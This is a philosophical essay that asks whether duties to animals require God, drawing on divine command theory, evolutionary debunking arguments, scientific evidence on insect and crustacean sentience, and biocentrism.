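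In *Mailbag*, the Christian philosopher David Baggett agrees that the man in the bar has a duty, but doubts that the duty is independent of God. He asks why anyone should keep promises in the first place, and he thinks a wrong against one's wife is first of all a wrong against God. He thinks the main question is which theory best explains all our duties together, and that a single example can't answer it.

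An example can test what a command contributes to a duty. Secular Frontier's *What could God's commands do for morality?* describes a world exactly like ours in which God exists and disapproves of the same things as here, but has never commanded anything. A man called Bill is wondering whether to torture a child. He reasons that it would cause terrible, needless suffering and that God strongly disapproves, but that it can't be wrong, since God has not forbidden it. Almost everyone will think Bill has made a dreadful mistake. Some theists would agree, because they hold that duties depend on what God wants us to do, whether or not he has commanded it. Adams would have to say that the torture is horrible but breaks no duty, and it is difficult to see what Bill gains by that, since other people could blame him just as severely.

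If we put the piglet in place of Wielenberg's wife, the farmer has a powerful reason to use the anaesthetic, and his only reason not to is to save fifty cents. If he hurts the piglet anyway, he has something to feel guilty about. But he has made no promise, and the piglet can't reproach him, so the case for a duty has to rely more on the kind of reason that pain provides.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz's idea of a *protected reason* may help here. It is a reason to do something together with a reason to disregard some of the considerations against it. An officer's order gives a soldier a reason to march and a reason to ignore his wish to sleep. Raz thinks that obligations are reasons of this kind, whatever their source. Pain sometimes seems to work in the same way. A boy who weighs the fun of burning a cat against the cat's pain, finds the pain slightly greater, and leaves the cat alone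 has done the right thing, but he should not have counted his fun at all. Rizzieri (2022) argues that moral reasons in general exclude other reasons instead of outweighing them, and that this undermines both Craig's and Evans's moral arguments.

If the cat's pain makes the boy's fun irrelevant, it already has much of the effect of a command. The fun seems just as irrelevant in Bill's world, where God has forbidden nothing. This counts against a theist's reply that the pain has this effect only because God has forbidden cruelty.

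### People who know of no command

Evans defines God's requirements as God's will for human beings "insofar as that will has been communicated to them". Many people are not aware that God has communicated anything. Mark, the agnostic vegetarian, may have thought honestly about whether God exists and found no good reason to believe it. If duties come from commands, and he has received none, it seems to follow that he has no duty to avoid hurting animals. Wes Morriston raised this objection in a 2009 article on reasonable non-believers, and Danaher (2014) reports in *The Epistemological Objection to Divine Command Theory* that Wielenberg has since taken it up.

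Whether a command creates a duty might depend on whether you know its source. For example, if you owe a friend a favour, he may be able to oblige you to lend him your car. An anonymous note telling you to leave the car outside with the keys in it creates no such duty, even if your friend wrote it.

Evans answers that people can recognise a duty without recognising that it is God's command. Mark's conscience tells him not to torture cats, and Evans can say that God commands him through it. Evans suggests that God may stay hidden at first as a kindness, so that people who ignore their duties are not knowingly defying him. Moral Apologetics' *Thinking Matters Talk* compares morality with light, which people could tell from darkness long before they knew it was electromagnetic radiation.

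This is a good answer for Mark, who has a working conscience, but Wielenberg extended the objection to psychopaths, who don't. If they can't grasp moral demands, God's commands would not reach them, and even their worst acts would break no duty. Flannagan (2021), in *The Psychopath Objection to Divine Command Theory*, replies that "obligation" is ambiguous. In the subjective sense, what someone ought to do depends on how things look to him, but in the objective sense it does not. A doctor who gives a patient the wrong drug because someone switched the labels does what he objectively ought not to do, though he has no reason to blame himself. A theist could likewise say that a psychopath who tortures a dog breaks an objective duty that he is unable to see. But this duty would have to come from a command that never reached him, and both Evans and Adams say that God has to communicate what he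 requires.

The answer about Mark also weakens Adams's explanation of why duties motivate us, which is that we value our relationship with whoever makes the demand. Mark knows of no such relationship with God, yet he feels as strongly as any believer that he must not hurt a cat. When he explains why, he talks about what it would be like for the cat. God may still be the source of Mark's duty, but Mark's sense of being bound doesn't depend on his relationship with God.

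### Can people make demands for an animal?

The American philosopher Stephen Darwall agrees with Adams that duty involves demands, but he thinks people can make them. Suppose you are standing on a man's foot. He might say that he is in pain and that pain is bad, which gives you a reason to move that has nothing to do with who he is. Or he might tell you to get off, as someone entitled to demand it. Darwall calls the second kind of reason *second-personal*, because one person addresses it to another and expects the other to accept it.

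According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Second Person Standpoint*, Darwall extends this to all moral obligation. To have a duty is to be accountable to others for meeting demands that are "in force" from the perspective of the moral community, which includes you, even if nobody voices them. On this account, when Craig asks "Who or what prohibits them?", the answer is that we do. Darwall and his followers would also deny that only God has the standing to hold people to account. God would have more knowledge and power than we do, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that being able to enforce a rule is different from being entitled to enforce it.

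Suppose you are standing on a dog's tail. The dog yelps, and you ought to move, even though it has not claimed any authority over you and can't address you as someone who could see that its complaint is just. If we had duties only to those who can make demands, we would have none to dogs or babies.

Other people can speak up for animals, however. A bystander may tell you to get off a dog's tail, just as he may tell you to get off a baby's foot. Guardians already press claims for those who cannot press their own, and when a guardian wins compensation for an injured child, the money belongs to the child. A follower of Darwall can say that the bystander acts for the dog in the same way, and that you have therefore wronged the dog, even though you answer to the bystander.

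But a guardian is entitled to complain because of what happened to the child, and a bystander is entitled to complain because you are hurting the dog. If the dog's pain justifies the bystander's demand that you stop standing on its tail, then you already had a reason to stop before anyone demanded it. The demand may still explain why you have to answer to anyone for doing it.

The same point applies to a society where every farmer castrates piglets without an anaesthetic and nobody objects. If duties depend on the demands people actually make, the farmers have no duties to the piglets. A follower of Darwall will want to say they do, because people would be justified in demanding better. Adams distrusts appeals to demands nobody has made. He doubts there is any fact about what an ideal community would freely demand, and says he would not care very much if there were. Bass (2023), in *Divine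 Command Theory without a Divine Commander*, is more confident about an imaginary judge. Bass thinks an *ideal observer* theory, on which duties depend on what someone fully informed and impartial would approve or require, is simpler than a theory that includes God.

A follower of Darwall doesn't need to guess what anyone would say, because he claims that people are entitled to object now, whether or not they ever do. They are presumably entitled to object because the knife hurts the piglet and the farmer could easily prevent the pain. They would be wrong to demand that he stop whistling, since that doesn't hurt the piglet.

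Unlike Darwall, the theist can still point to someone who actually makes the demand in every case. If the last human alive beats a dog because he is bored, no other person is left to object, but God, if he exists, can still forbid it. Without God, the man is the only remaining member of the moral community. He can tell himself to stop, and he would be right to, because he is hurting the dog for no good reason. If he never does, nobody will hold him to account, but it's hard to believe that beating the dog became permissible when the last person who might have objected died.

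## Does evolution explain away the belief that animal pain matters?

Natural selection might have given us the conviction that it would be wrong for the last man alive to beat his dog, whether or not that conviction is true. Craig uses this point against naturalists. Gel quotes him as saying that, on their view, morality is a by-product of evolution that helped our species survive. If "the film of evolutionary history were rewound and shot anew", creatures with very different values might have appeared, and Craig asks what right we have to call our morality objective rather than theirs.

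Charles Darwin wrote that if people grew up in the same conditions as hive-bees, unmarried females would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers", and mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters.

The bees' disagreement with us does not show that nobody is right. Kahane (2014) points out in *Evolution and Impartiality* that the origin of a belief can take away our justification for holding it, but can't show that the belief is false. Craig's first premise is about whether duties would exist without God, but his story about evolution could show at most that people in a godless world wouldn't know their duties.

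The possibility that evolution could have gone differently also threatens some beliefs more than others. Mogensen (2014), in *Evolutionary debunking arguments in ethics*, rejects the best-known evolutionary arguments but thinks one can succeed if it appeals to accidents of descent. A whale's tail is horizontal because of the animals whales descend from, and our moral outlook may reflect equally arbitrary facts about our ancestors. Concern for the pain of other species could easily have failed to appear, but hatred of one's own pain is less accidental, since almost any animal that could feel pain would presumably come to hate it.

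### Street's dilemma

The most influential version of the argument is in Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). She argues against the view that some things are good, bad or obligatory independently of all our evaluative attitudes, such as our desires, feelings of approval and judgements about reasons. Nagel and Wielenberg both hold a view of this kind.

Street begins by observing that people nearly everywhere think they have reason to stay alive, to put their own children before strangers, and to return favours. Hardly anyone thinks that a kindness is a reason to harm the person who did it, and creatures with that attitude would have left few descendants. Chimpanzees seem to share some of our tendencies, since they help others that have groomed or fed them. Street thinks we inherit basic feelings that some things call for certain responses, rather than our considered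 moral beliefs. But she thinks those beliefs would have been very different if the feelings had been different.

She then asks realists how these evolutionary pressures are related to moral truth, and finds trouble with either answer:

1. There is no relation. In that case, trusting our moral beliefs is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. We might arrive, but only by luck.
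2. There is a relation, because our ancestors survived partly by recognising moral truths. Street thinks this is bad science. Returning favours helped our ancestors because it led to cooperation, and it would have done so whether or not they had any real reason to return them. The feeling that a favour calls for a return works like the reflex that pulls a hand off a hot surface.

A realist who gives the first answer might hope that careful thought can correct evolution's influence on our values. Street replies that we can only test some of our values against others, and evolution has shaped them all. She also doubts that a capacity to detect moral truths arose as a side effect of something else, since such a specialised capacity is no more likely than the human eye to have arisen by chance.

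She can't believe that we are wrong about nearly everything, so she gives up realism instead. Kahane notes that Nagel, in *Mind and Cosmos*, was willing to question evolutionary theory on such grounds.

### What would be left of duties to animals?

Street knows that pain is one of the strongest reasons for being a realist, so she poses a separate dilemma about it. She considers only whether pain gives the sufferer a reason to stop it, because if realism fails for that claim, it will also fail for the claim that the sufferer's pain gives other people a reason to stop it.

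Suppose a sensation can be pain even if the person who has it doesn't mind it. Street imagines a patient with a broken leg who takes a miracle drug and comes to enjoy the sensation. He has other reasons to let the leg heal, such as wanting to walk, but it is implausible that the sensation itself still gives him a reason to stop it. Suppose instead that a sensation is pain only if the creature feels that it calls for relief. Then pain may always be bad for the creature, but its badness depends on the creature's attitude, which realists are supposed to deny.

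In Street's view, nothing was valuable until creatures began to value things. Many animals do this without reflecting, so a dog's pain can be bad for the dog whatever people think about dogs. But on the kind of theory Street uses as an example, what a person has reason to do about that pain depends on what he would judge after making his own values fit together. A pig farmer who would be furious if a vet operated on his dog without an anaesthetic may have a reason to spare his piglets, even if he has never realized it. A man whose delight in hurting cats fits with everything else he cares about would have no reason to stop, though other people could still have excellent reasons to stop him.

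A realist can accept much of what Street says about pain. She allows that, on a realist view, Hitler's depravity depended on his own attitudes, since he would not have been depraved if he had valued peace. The realist denies only that it depends on what anyone thinks *about* those attitudes. Similarly, a dog's pain might be bad because the dog hates it, and this could be true whatever anyone believes, though the realist still has to explain how we know it.

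### Do we know that pain is bad from having it?

Kahane argues that knowing what pain is like is different from knowing that it is bad. This is his reply to the obvious objection that anyone who has burned a hand knows pain is bad. However well we know the experience, evolution could have made us believe that it is bad.

Bramble (2017), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments and Our Shared Hatred of Pain*, doubts that evolution explains the belief that pain is bad. An animal that already hates pain will try to avoid injury, so also believing that pain is bad would do little to help it survive. Someone could answer that the belief comes from the hatred, which evolved because it was useful. Bramble suggests that animals may instead have been disposed to hate pain before injuries hurt, because pain really is bad. Animals whose injuries happened to hurt would then have avoided injury better and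 left more descendants.

This argument is ingenious, but it requires animals to have been ready to hate pain before pain was useful to them. It seems simpler to suppose that pain and the hatred of it evolved together as a warning system. Bramble objects that any feeling would have served as the warning, whereas pain seems to deserve our hatred. But a feeling that evolved to make animals desperate to escape it would probably seem to deserve hatred too.

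Still, if a sensation isn't pain unless the creature minds it, evolution needs to explain only why broken bones produce a sensation that animals mind. It doesn't also need to explain a coincidence between minding pain and pain's being bad for the one who minds it. Having been burned may therefore be enough for us to know that burns are bad for whoever has them, but it doesn't show that a pig's burn gives us a reason to help the pig.

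### The third factor

Some realists answer Street by looking for a third factor that would connect moral beliefs with moral facts even if the facts don't cause the beliefs. Similarly, a falling barometer and a storm go together because low air pressure causes both, though neither causes the other.

Wielenberg's version, which the theistic website Moral Apologetics discusses in *Wielenberg on Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, is about rights:

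1. Certain mental abilities, such as reason, evolved because they helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce.
2. If there are any rights at all, beings with these abilities have them.
3. The same abilities lead people to believe that they have rights.
4. So if there are rights, it is no coincidence that people who believe they have them are correct.

This doesn't help a piglet, which may lack the abilities in question, but we can construct a similar argument about pain. The piglet's pain makes it scream. People have evolved to respond to cries of distress, so the scream leads them to believe that something bad is happening. If pain is bad, the same pain that produced the belief also makes it true. (The argument works less well for fish, which don't scream.)

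The weak point of this reply is its assumption that pain is bad. Darwin's bees could equally assume that sisters ought to kill their brothers, and conclude that evolution happened to lead them to a true belief. Defenders of the reply answer that we can't show our eyesight to be reliable without relying on some of what we see, and that morality should not have to meet a higher standard. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that Street's dilemma adds nothing to the worries realists already had. As Kahane explains the argument, if pain is bad, evolution pushed us towards a true belief. If it isn't, we are badly mistaken about value, but we would be mistaken even if nobody knew about evolution.

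A person who is confident that pain is bad can learn where that confidence came from without having to give it up. But learning this gives no new reason for the belief to someone who has begun to doubt it, or to someone who agrees that his own pain is bad but doesn't see why a piglet's should concern him.

### Gel's rational bees

Gel first answers the debunking argument by treating the bees like Linville's rational wolves and accepting that they would have different duties from ours. "Parents ought to care for their offspring" is short for "*Human* parents ought to care for their offspring", and the bees could reject it for themselves without contradicting us. Gel compares this with health, where a diet that is good for fish may be bad for people, and both facts are objective. He quotes a theist, the Thomist philosopher Edward Feser, who suggests that perhaps God could make creatures for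 whom torturing babies for fun would be good.

This removes the disagreement between us and the bees, but it does little to support duties to animals. Our inherited inclinations include a fondness for meat and, often, indifference to how the animals we eat lived. If these inclinations show what our nature aims at, Gel would need some way to tell which ones belong to a good human life and which to correct.

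His second answer, that all rational beings should respect one another's dignity, supplies one. A rational bee might feel a strong urge to kill her daughter and still recognise that she must not, as people have learned to resist some of their animal impulses. Gel admits that a naturalist would then have to explain what this dignity is and how we came to detect it through reason. He also bases it solely on being rational, so his argument covers the bee's daughter but not animals that aren't rational, such as pigs.

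### Caring about other species

Natural selection easily explains why people care about their children, and about allies who may return a favour. It much less easily explains why someone would give up bacon for the sake of pigs she will never meet. In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012) count this in favour of a principle they take from the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, that one individual's good matters no more than another's. Believing this principle would have hindered our ancestors by leading them to spend food and effort on strangers. De Lazari-Radek and Singer think people came to believe it through reasoning, which evolved because it solved practical problems but also allows us to discover truths that don't help us survive. They think evolution does explain the belief that our own families matter more, and that this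 explanation undermines the belief.

A belief that doesn't help people survive can still come from a source that has nothing to do with truth. Kahane warns against "comforting just *not* so stories", confident assertions that evolution can't explain some belief the author holds. People may feel for puppies and piglets, for example, because they evolved to respond to the large eyes and helpless cries of human babies. But that response can't fully explain why some people worry about rats or fish, which look nothing like babies. These people often reached that concern by argument, starting from animals they already cared about.

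De Lazari-Radek and Singer appeal to thinkers in Judaism, Christianity, Confucianism, Buddhism and Hinduism to show that people who reason well converge on impartiality. Crisp (2025) finds the principles of these traditions far removed from Sidgwick's, and adds that an egoist could point out that the same traditions approve of some self-love. He also notes that pure egoism is as hard to explain by natural selection as pure impartiality, since selection favours some concern for relatives.

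Kahane objects that Sidgwick's principle requires us to count everyone's good equally but doesn't specify what anyone's good consists in. For that we need other beliefs, such as the belief that suffering is bad, and these are the easiest of all to explain by natural selection. If such an explanation undermines the belief that our families matter more, it also undermines the belief that suffering is bad. We would then have to treat a pig's good impartially with no reason to think that pain is bad for the pig. The ideas of the good life most likely to survive would be odd ones, such as the ascetic contemplation of philosophy or celibate communion with God. But if we can defend the belief that suffering is bad, by trusting reflection or by a third-factor reply, then people who favour their own families can defend their belief in the same way. Kahane had already argued in *Evolutionary Debunking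 Arguments* (2011) that such arguments are hard to limit to only some of our values.

Kahane is right that de Lazari-Radek and Singer can't use evolution to discredit partiality while exempting the belief that pain is bad, unless Bramble can show that the belief about pain has a better origin. But they wanted to defeat partiality altogether, which a defender of animals doesn't need to do. A mother may have stronger duties to her own child than to any pig, and it can still be wrong to cut a piglet without an anaesthetic to save fifty cents. The defender can hold both beliefs without appealing to evolution. But then she can't dismiss Cohen's preference for his own species as a mere product of evolution, and has to argue that it doesn't justify discounting a rat's pain.

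### Does God explain moral knowledge better?

A theist has a simple answer to Street. If God wanted people to know right from wrong, he could have guided evolution, or set it up from the start, so that their consciences would be roughly reliable. It would then be no accident that our moral beliefs match the truth. This is an advantage over views on which the match is luck or has to be assumed. Gel adds that theism might lead us to expect a more uniform morality among rational species, if there are others.

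The history of attitudes to animals fits this answer less well. In the thirteenth century Thomas Aquinas, probably the most influential Catholic theologian, explained biblical rules against cruelty to animals largely as a way to protect other people, which was also Kant's concern. Crowds in Elizabethan England, nearly all of them Christians, paid to watch dogs attack a chained bear. Believers also led some of the reforms. Arthur Broome, an Anglican priest, called the 1824 meeting that founded what is now the RSPCA. But if God designed conscience to reveal our duties, and sparing animals is one of them, it is surprising that so many devout people missed it for so long.

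Theists can explain why people have been slow to recognize duties to animals by saying that sin clouds the conscience, or that God leaves people to work some things out for themselves, as he left them to discover medicine. Unbelievers have hardly been quicker to recognize these duties. But people have generally recognized duties to their children sooner than duties to animals, which is what we would expect if natural selection gave us our first sympathies and reasoning slowly extended them.

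The theist also has to trust his conscience before he can use God to vouch for it, because he first needs to believe that God is good and wouldn't deceive him. If evolution could have made us admire kindness whether or not kindness is good, it could also have made us call a kind creator good when he wasn't. A theist can reasonably reply that he has to start somewhere, but someone who starts from the belief that a dog's pain is bad can give the same reply.

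## What about animals that feel nothing?

Suppose we can trust the belief that a dog's pain is bad and gives people a duty to the dog. Craig would still object that awareness of pain is the wrong basis for duties to animals, because "not all animals are sentient".

Sentience may be sufficient for being owed something without being necessary. A broken leg is a good reason to take someone to hospital, even though other patients are there for pneumonia. Likewise, a piglet's pain could be enough to give the farmer a duty to it, even if people have duties to sponges for a different reason, or have no duties to sponges. Craig's conclusion doesn't follow because he assumes, without giving a reason, that whatever grounds our duties to some animals must ground duties to all of them.

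Craig's objection does have force against *sentientism*, the view that all and only sentient beings matter morally for their own sake. Singer, a sentientist, thinks that a being that can neither suffer nor enjoy anything has no interests for us to consider. But a sentientist can agree that sponges feel nothing, since that is why he thinks we owe them nothing. To refute sentientism, Craig needs an animal that feels nothing but that we clearly ought to spare anyway. His example was a fly whose wings someone plucks off for fun.

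### The evidence on invertebrates

In his 2016 answer, Craig quoted a review by the neuroscientist Christof Koch and others, who said we do not know whether a bee in a maze chooses its path consciously. Craig took this to mean that many animals "may not even be conscious", then stated flatly that some are not sentient. That is almost certainly true of sponges. If he meant bees, he went beyond what Koch had said, and scientists have learned much about insects since.

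In 2021 Birch and his colleagues drew up eight signs of sentience for a report to the British government on octopuses, crabs and their relatives. Fischer, Gottlieb and colleagues (2025), in *Defending and refining the Birch et al. (2021) precautionary framework*, describe them roughly as follows:

1. The animal has nociceptors.
2. Its brain has regions that combine information from different senses.
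3. Nerves connect the nociceptors to those regions.
4. Painkillers, or similar chemicals of its own, change how it responds to harm.
5. It weighs harm against reward, for example by putting up with more heat to get better food.
6. It tends or guards the injured part of its body in a flexible way.
7. It learns new ways to avoid whatever harmed it.
8. When injured, it seeks out painkillers.

Birch and his colleagues say there is "strong evidence" of sentience if scientists are confident that an animal meets at least five of these criteria. They don't mean that its sentience is proven, or even more likely than not. Unconscious people meet the first four criteria, and rats without the upper parts of their brains still protect themselves flexibly.

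*Can insects feel pain?* (Gibbons, Crump and colleagues, 2022) applied the same criteria to six orders of insects. Chittka Lab's *Insects may feel pain, says growing evidence* gives the results for adult insects and the earlier score for octopuses. The score for crabs and lobsters comes from a summary by Barrett, Chittka and colleagues.

| Animals | Criteria met, out of eight |
|---|---|
| Octopuses | 7 |
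| Flies and mosquitoes | 6 |
| Cockroaches and termites | 6 |
| Crabs and lobsters | 5 |
| Bees, wasps and ants | 4 |
| Butterflies and moths | 3 |
| Crickets and grasshoppers | 3 |
| Beetles | 2 |

This is not a ranking of how much each animal feels. Beetles come last mainly because few scientists have studied them, and Barrett and colleagues found no good evidence that any insect failed a criterion, though Fischer and colleagues mention one negative result from a study of whether insects in the bee and ant group seek out painkillers. The scores also cover diverse groups. Most of the evidence on bees, wasps and ants comes from fairly large social species, although most species in that order are tiny parasitic wasps that live alone. There is less evidence on larvae than on adults.

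Newer experiments have filled some of the gaps. In one from 2026, described in Smithsonian magazine's *Can Insects Feel Pain?*, Thomas White and his colleagues held 80 house crickets still and touched one antenna of each for five seconds with a soldering iron at 65 °C. On other occasions they used a cold iron, or just held the cricket. Observers who did not know which treatment each cricket had received then watched ten minutes of film. The crickets were more than twice as likely to groom the antenna after the hot iron as after the cold one, and they spent about four times as long on it as when no iron had touched them. *Flexible Self-Protection as Evidence of Pain-Like States in House Crickets* reports that they did this equally in calm and stressful surroundings. A simple withdrawal reflex would have ended quickly, though the rats with missing brain parts give us reason not to treat wound-tending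 as proof of pain.

Vorjans, Barrett and Czaczkes (2026), in *Chronic pain-like responses revealed by allodynia and hyperalgesia*, looked for effects of injury that last for days. After a nerve injury, people may feel pain from mild warmth or a light touch. The experimenters anaesthetised 300 black garden ants, cut the foot off one leg of 100 of them, burned the same foot of another 100, and only handled the rest. They then put the ants on a hot plate and raised the temperature in steps. Four days later, the ants that had lost a foot began to hurry at 36 °C, and the uninjured ants at 38 °C. Results for the burned ants were mixed, perhaps because the burn had done too much damage. Thirty of them died, compared with 13 of the uninjured ants. A difference of two degrees is small, and a nervous system could become more sensitive without any feeling. But worker ants readily sacrifice themselves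 for the colony, so we would expect them to be among the last insects to show anything like chronic pain.

There is now a little evidence about pleasure too. Smithsonian magazine's *Bumblebees Seem to Lick Their Lips After Sweet Treats* reports that one chemical made bees less eager to drink sugar but increased their apparent signs of enjoyment when they drank it. This looks like the difference between wanting something and liking it. In Macquarie University's *Bees ‘facial expressions’ may be a sign of their inner lives*, the researchers say they have not shown that bees feel either.

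Some of the best evidence of feeling in crustaceans comes from hermit crabs, which live in the empty shells of other animals. *A History of Pain Studies and Changing Attitudes* describes how Elwood and Appel gave crabs gradually increasing electric shocks inside their shells. The crabs first flinched at the same voltage in either kind of shell, good or poor, but they abandoned a poor shell at a lower voltage than a good one. The flinch was probably a reflex, but the crabs seem to have considered the shell's quality in deciding whether to leave. Kasiouras, Rotllant and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of analgesia on the response to a noxious stimulus*, tested drugs on 105 Norway lobsters in seven groups of 15. During a ten-second shock, lobsters flipped their tails less if they had been in water containing the anaesthetic lidocaine or had been injected with aspirin. This is weaker evidence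 of feeling than the crabs provide, since lidocaine blocks the signals in sensory nerves and would also weaken a reflex.

Mussels are molluscs, like octopuses, but they are a much harder case. They have only a few small clusters of nerve cells, and the adults stay in one place, so they would have less to learn from pain than a crab would. Jellyfish have a net of nerves and no brain, although box jellyfish can learn to avoid obstacles they have bumped into. In the discussion of the summary by Barrett and colleagues, Meghan Barrett adds that one species of roundworm almost certainly fails the second criterion, because scientists have mapped its whole nervous system and found no region of the right kind. Sponges have no nerve cells.

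### Are flies a good example?

Flies are a poor example of an invertebrate that feels nothing. They meet six of the eight criteria, one more than the crabs and lobsters that British law has recognised as sentient since 2022. Hungry flies are slower to jump away from extreme heat than well-fed ones. Headless flies can still jump, but hunger doesn't slow them, so the brain must be involved in the delay.

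Jones, Sustar and colleagues (2025), in *Ascending nociceptive pathways drive rapid escape and sustained avoidance in adult Drosophila*, bred fruit flies in which red light switched on one kind of sensory nerve cell at a time. Activating most kinds made the flies briefly pause or groom themselves. But activating certain cells in the abdomen, which also respond to a 40 °C probe, made the flies run and jump, and they avoided the lit part of the arena for at least 30 seconds after the light went off. Almost half of these cells' connections lead to neurons that run up to the brain, compared with less than 30% for touch cells. In a repeat of part of the test, headless flies kicked and groomed but never ran.

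None of these flies lost a wing, but Vorjans and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which fruit flies lost a leg. For up to three weeks afterwards, the flies tried to escape from warmth that had not bothered them before. The injury had killed nerve cells that normally dampen danger signals.

This doesn't prove that losing a wing hurts a fly, and the philosophers in the PhilPapers survey were almost evenly divided over whether flies are conscious. But Craig needs an animal that we can be confident feels nothing, and a fly isn't one. If we recoil from a person who plucks off a fly's wings, it may be because we imagine what it is like for the fly. Few people recoil in the same way from someone cutting up a living sponge, although sponges fit Craig's description much better.

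### What to do when we don't know

Until the 1980s many surgeons believed that babies could not feel pain and rarely gave them anaesthetics. They dismissed the screaming and writhing as "just reflexes", according to Chittka Lab. They would have done far less harm if they had considered the consequences of being wrong.

One way to allow for such mistakes is *precaution*. We choose a level of evidence short of proof, such as five of Birch's criteria, and take reasonable steps to protect any animal that reaches it. Another way is to go by *expected value*, which means multiplying how much is at stake by how likely it is. Suppose that for the same money we could save one of three groups from a death that will be painful if they can feel pain. The figures are invented:

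| Group | Chance that they feel pain | Number of animals | Expected number in pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flies | 30% | 10,000 | 3,000 |
| Beetles | 10% | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Roundworms | 1 in a million | 1 trillion | 1,000,000 |

If we protect only animals that meet five criteria, we will save the flies and ignore a million beetles, perhaps just because nobody has done the experiments. Going by expected value, we would save the roundworms, which almost certainly feel nothing. A roundworm's pain might be much milder than a beetle's, and if it counted for a thousandth as much, the beetles would come first. But nobody knows whether a thousandth is right, so the calculation is less exact than it looks. It seems sensible to compare numbers only among animals with a serious chance of being sentient, and to count a lower chance as serious when the animals are easy to protect.

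Fischer and colleagues defend Birch's threshold of five out of eight criteria by comparing insects with birds. In 1970 the United States extended its Animal Welfare Act to birds, though not to those on farms or in laboratories. Birds clearly met only three of the criteria on the evidence available in 1969. Fischer and colleagues argue that if it was right to protect birds then, today's better evidence for some insects must justify at least some moral concern for them. We may approve of the decision about birds partly because later research supported it, and a guess that turned out well is a poor guide to how much evidence lawmakers should require. But someone who thinks the decision was reasonable at the time can hardly demand near-certainty before giving flies any moral concern.

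In Craig's own examples, both methods give the same answers he does. People gain nothing worthwhile by pulling the wings off a fly, so even a small chance of hurting it is a good reason to stop. Spraying mosquitoes may hurt them too, but it can save people from malaria. A sentientist can therefore agree with Craig in both cases without appealing to a command to look after the Earth.

These answers rely on the chance that flies feel something. If flies feel nothing, a man who plucks the wings off one without knowing this has been reckless, like a drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone, but he has not wronged the fly.

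### If flies really feel nothing

If neuroscientists proved that flies have no conscious experience, a sentientist would say that we owe flies nothing for their own sake. We might still have reasons to protect them, because they pollinate plants and feed swallows, but pulling the wings off a fly would no more wrong the fly than pulling the petals off a daisy wrongs the daisy. This is much easier to accept than the view that we owe nothing to pigs. Some people will still feel that something is wrong with a person who pulls the wings off flies.

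Craig's explanation was that such a man violates duties about "the kind of person he ought to become". On this account, the wrong lies in the man's character rather than in what happens to the fly. Hume could say the same, since people who take an impartial view dislike a man who enjoys maiming things. Gel could too, since such enjoyment may have no place in a good human life. Craig would answer that without God nobody has a duty to become one kind of person rather than another. But this repeats his claim about objectivity, which applies just as much to duties to dogs, so the fly example gives it no extra support.

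Whether the man has a bad character also depends on what he enjoys. If he pulls the wings off flies hoping that it hurts them, he is cruel even if flies feel nothing. Someone who sticks pins into a doll to hurt its owner by magic is also cruel, even though the magic doesn't work. In both cases the fault is wanting to cause pain, so the badness of pain still explains it. But if the man knows that flies feel nothing and simply likes the way the wings come off, it is hard to see what vice he is showing, unless there is already something bad about damaging a living thing.

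### Can something have interests without feeling?

Some philosophers defend *biocentrism*, the view that every living organism matters morally for its own sake. In an influential 1978 article, the American philosopher Kenneth Goodpaster argued that we owe moral consideration to whatever we can benefit or harm, including plants. A tree needs water and light, and we can help or damage it whether or not it feels anything. He also pointed out that the ability to feel probably evolved because it helps animals avoid threats to their lives. To him, this suggested that feeling serves something more important, and that it would be arbitrary to care only about organisms that feel. Goodpaster did not think that all organisms must count equally. A blade of grass might deserve so little consideration that we could hardly ever act on that consideration.

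His point about evolution is not very persuasive. Romantic love probably evolved because it helped people raise children, but a childless couple's love isn't worth any less. Similarly, pain may have evolved to keep animals alive and yet matter more than survival does. Most of us would rather put a dying dog to sleep than have it live another week in agony.

Paul Taylor gave the most detailed version of biocentrism in *Respect for Nature* (1986). He called each organism a "teleological center of life", meaning that everything it does tends towards its own survival, growth and reproduction. An oak does not care about these things, but they make up its own good, which we can understand without asking what is useful to us. Taylor realised that this doesn't show that anyone ought to respect the oak. He thought people would come to respect it if they accepted four beliefs about nature: humans belong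 to the community of life on the same terms as other species, all species depend on one another, every organism pursues its own good, and humans are not inherently superior.

Taylor allowed people to kill organisms that threaten their lives or health, so he could approve of spraying the mosquitoes while condemning the man with the flies. His outlook therefore supports Craig's judgements in both cases without God, even if flies feel nothing. But it isn't clear why anyone who accepts its biology should accept its ethics. We can know that we depend on bacteria, and that bacteria pursue their own good, without thinking that we owe them anything. Taylor also held that all organisms have the same inherent worth, so someone who pulls up a dandelion would need a justification that doesn't treat it as worth less than he is.

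Sentientists usually reply that nothing can be good *for* a dandelion, because it doesn't mind what happens to it. Raffaele Rodogno challenged this assumption in a 2010 article on sentientism and wellbeing. Whether anything can be good for a dandelion depends partly on what wellbeing is. If wellbeing is pleasure, dandelions have none. But Darwall, for example, holds that what is good for someone is what we should want for him insofar as we care about him. A gardener can care about an old pear tree and want it to recover from a disease for its own sake, not just for the pears. On such a theory, it is hard to deny that the tree has wellbeing without assuming from the start that we can only really care about things that feel.

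So there may be a sense in which an unfeeling fly is better off with its wings. John Basl argues in *The Death of the Ethic of Life* (2019) that this sort of good cannot matter morally, because artefacts would have it too. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If an organism that feels nothing has interests, it has them because its parts and activities are *for* something. A root, for example, is for taking up water.
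2. Roots are for taking up water because natural selection favoured plants whose roots did this well.
3. The parts of artefacts are also for something, because people chose them for what they do. The spiral of a corkscrew is for gripping the cork.
4. So if damage to its roots is bad for a plant, rust is bad for a corkscrew.
5. But nobody owes a corkscrew anything for its own sake.
6. So interests of this kind don't give anyone a duty.

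Taylor had already tried to exclude machines on the grounds that their purposes come from the people who make them, whereas an organism's purposes are its own. Basl answers that it shouldn't matter where a purpose came from. Farmers have shaped wheat to suit themselves for thousands of years, and if engineers built a bacterium identical to a natural one, it would be odd to say only the natural one had interests.

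A biocentrist could point out that organisms grow, feed and repair themselves, and corkscrews don't, but he still has to explain why this difference matters morally. If someone invented a corkscrew that could scrape off its own rust, we would not owe it anything. Biocentrists may find a better account of what is special about life, but until they do, the interest that a fly that feels nothing has in keeping its wings seems a weak basis for a duty.

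### Is feeling really what matters?

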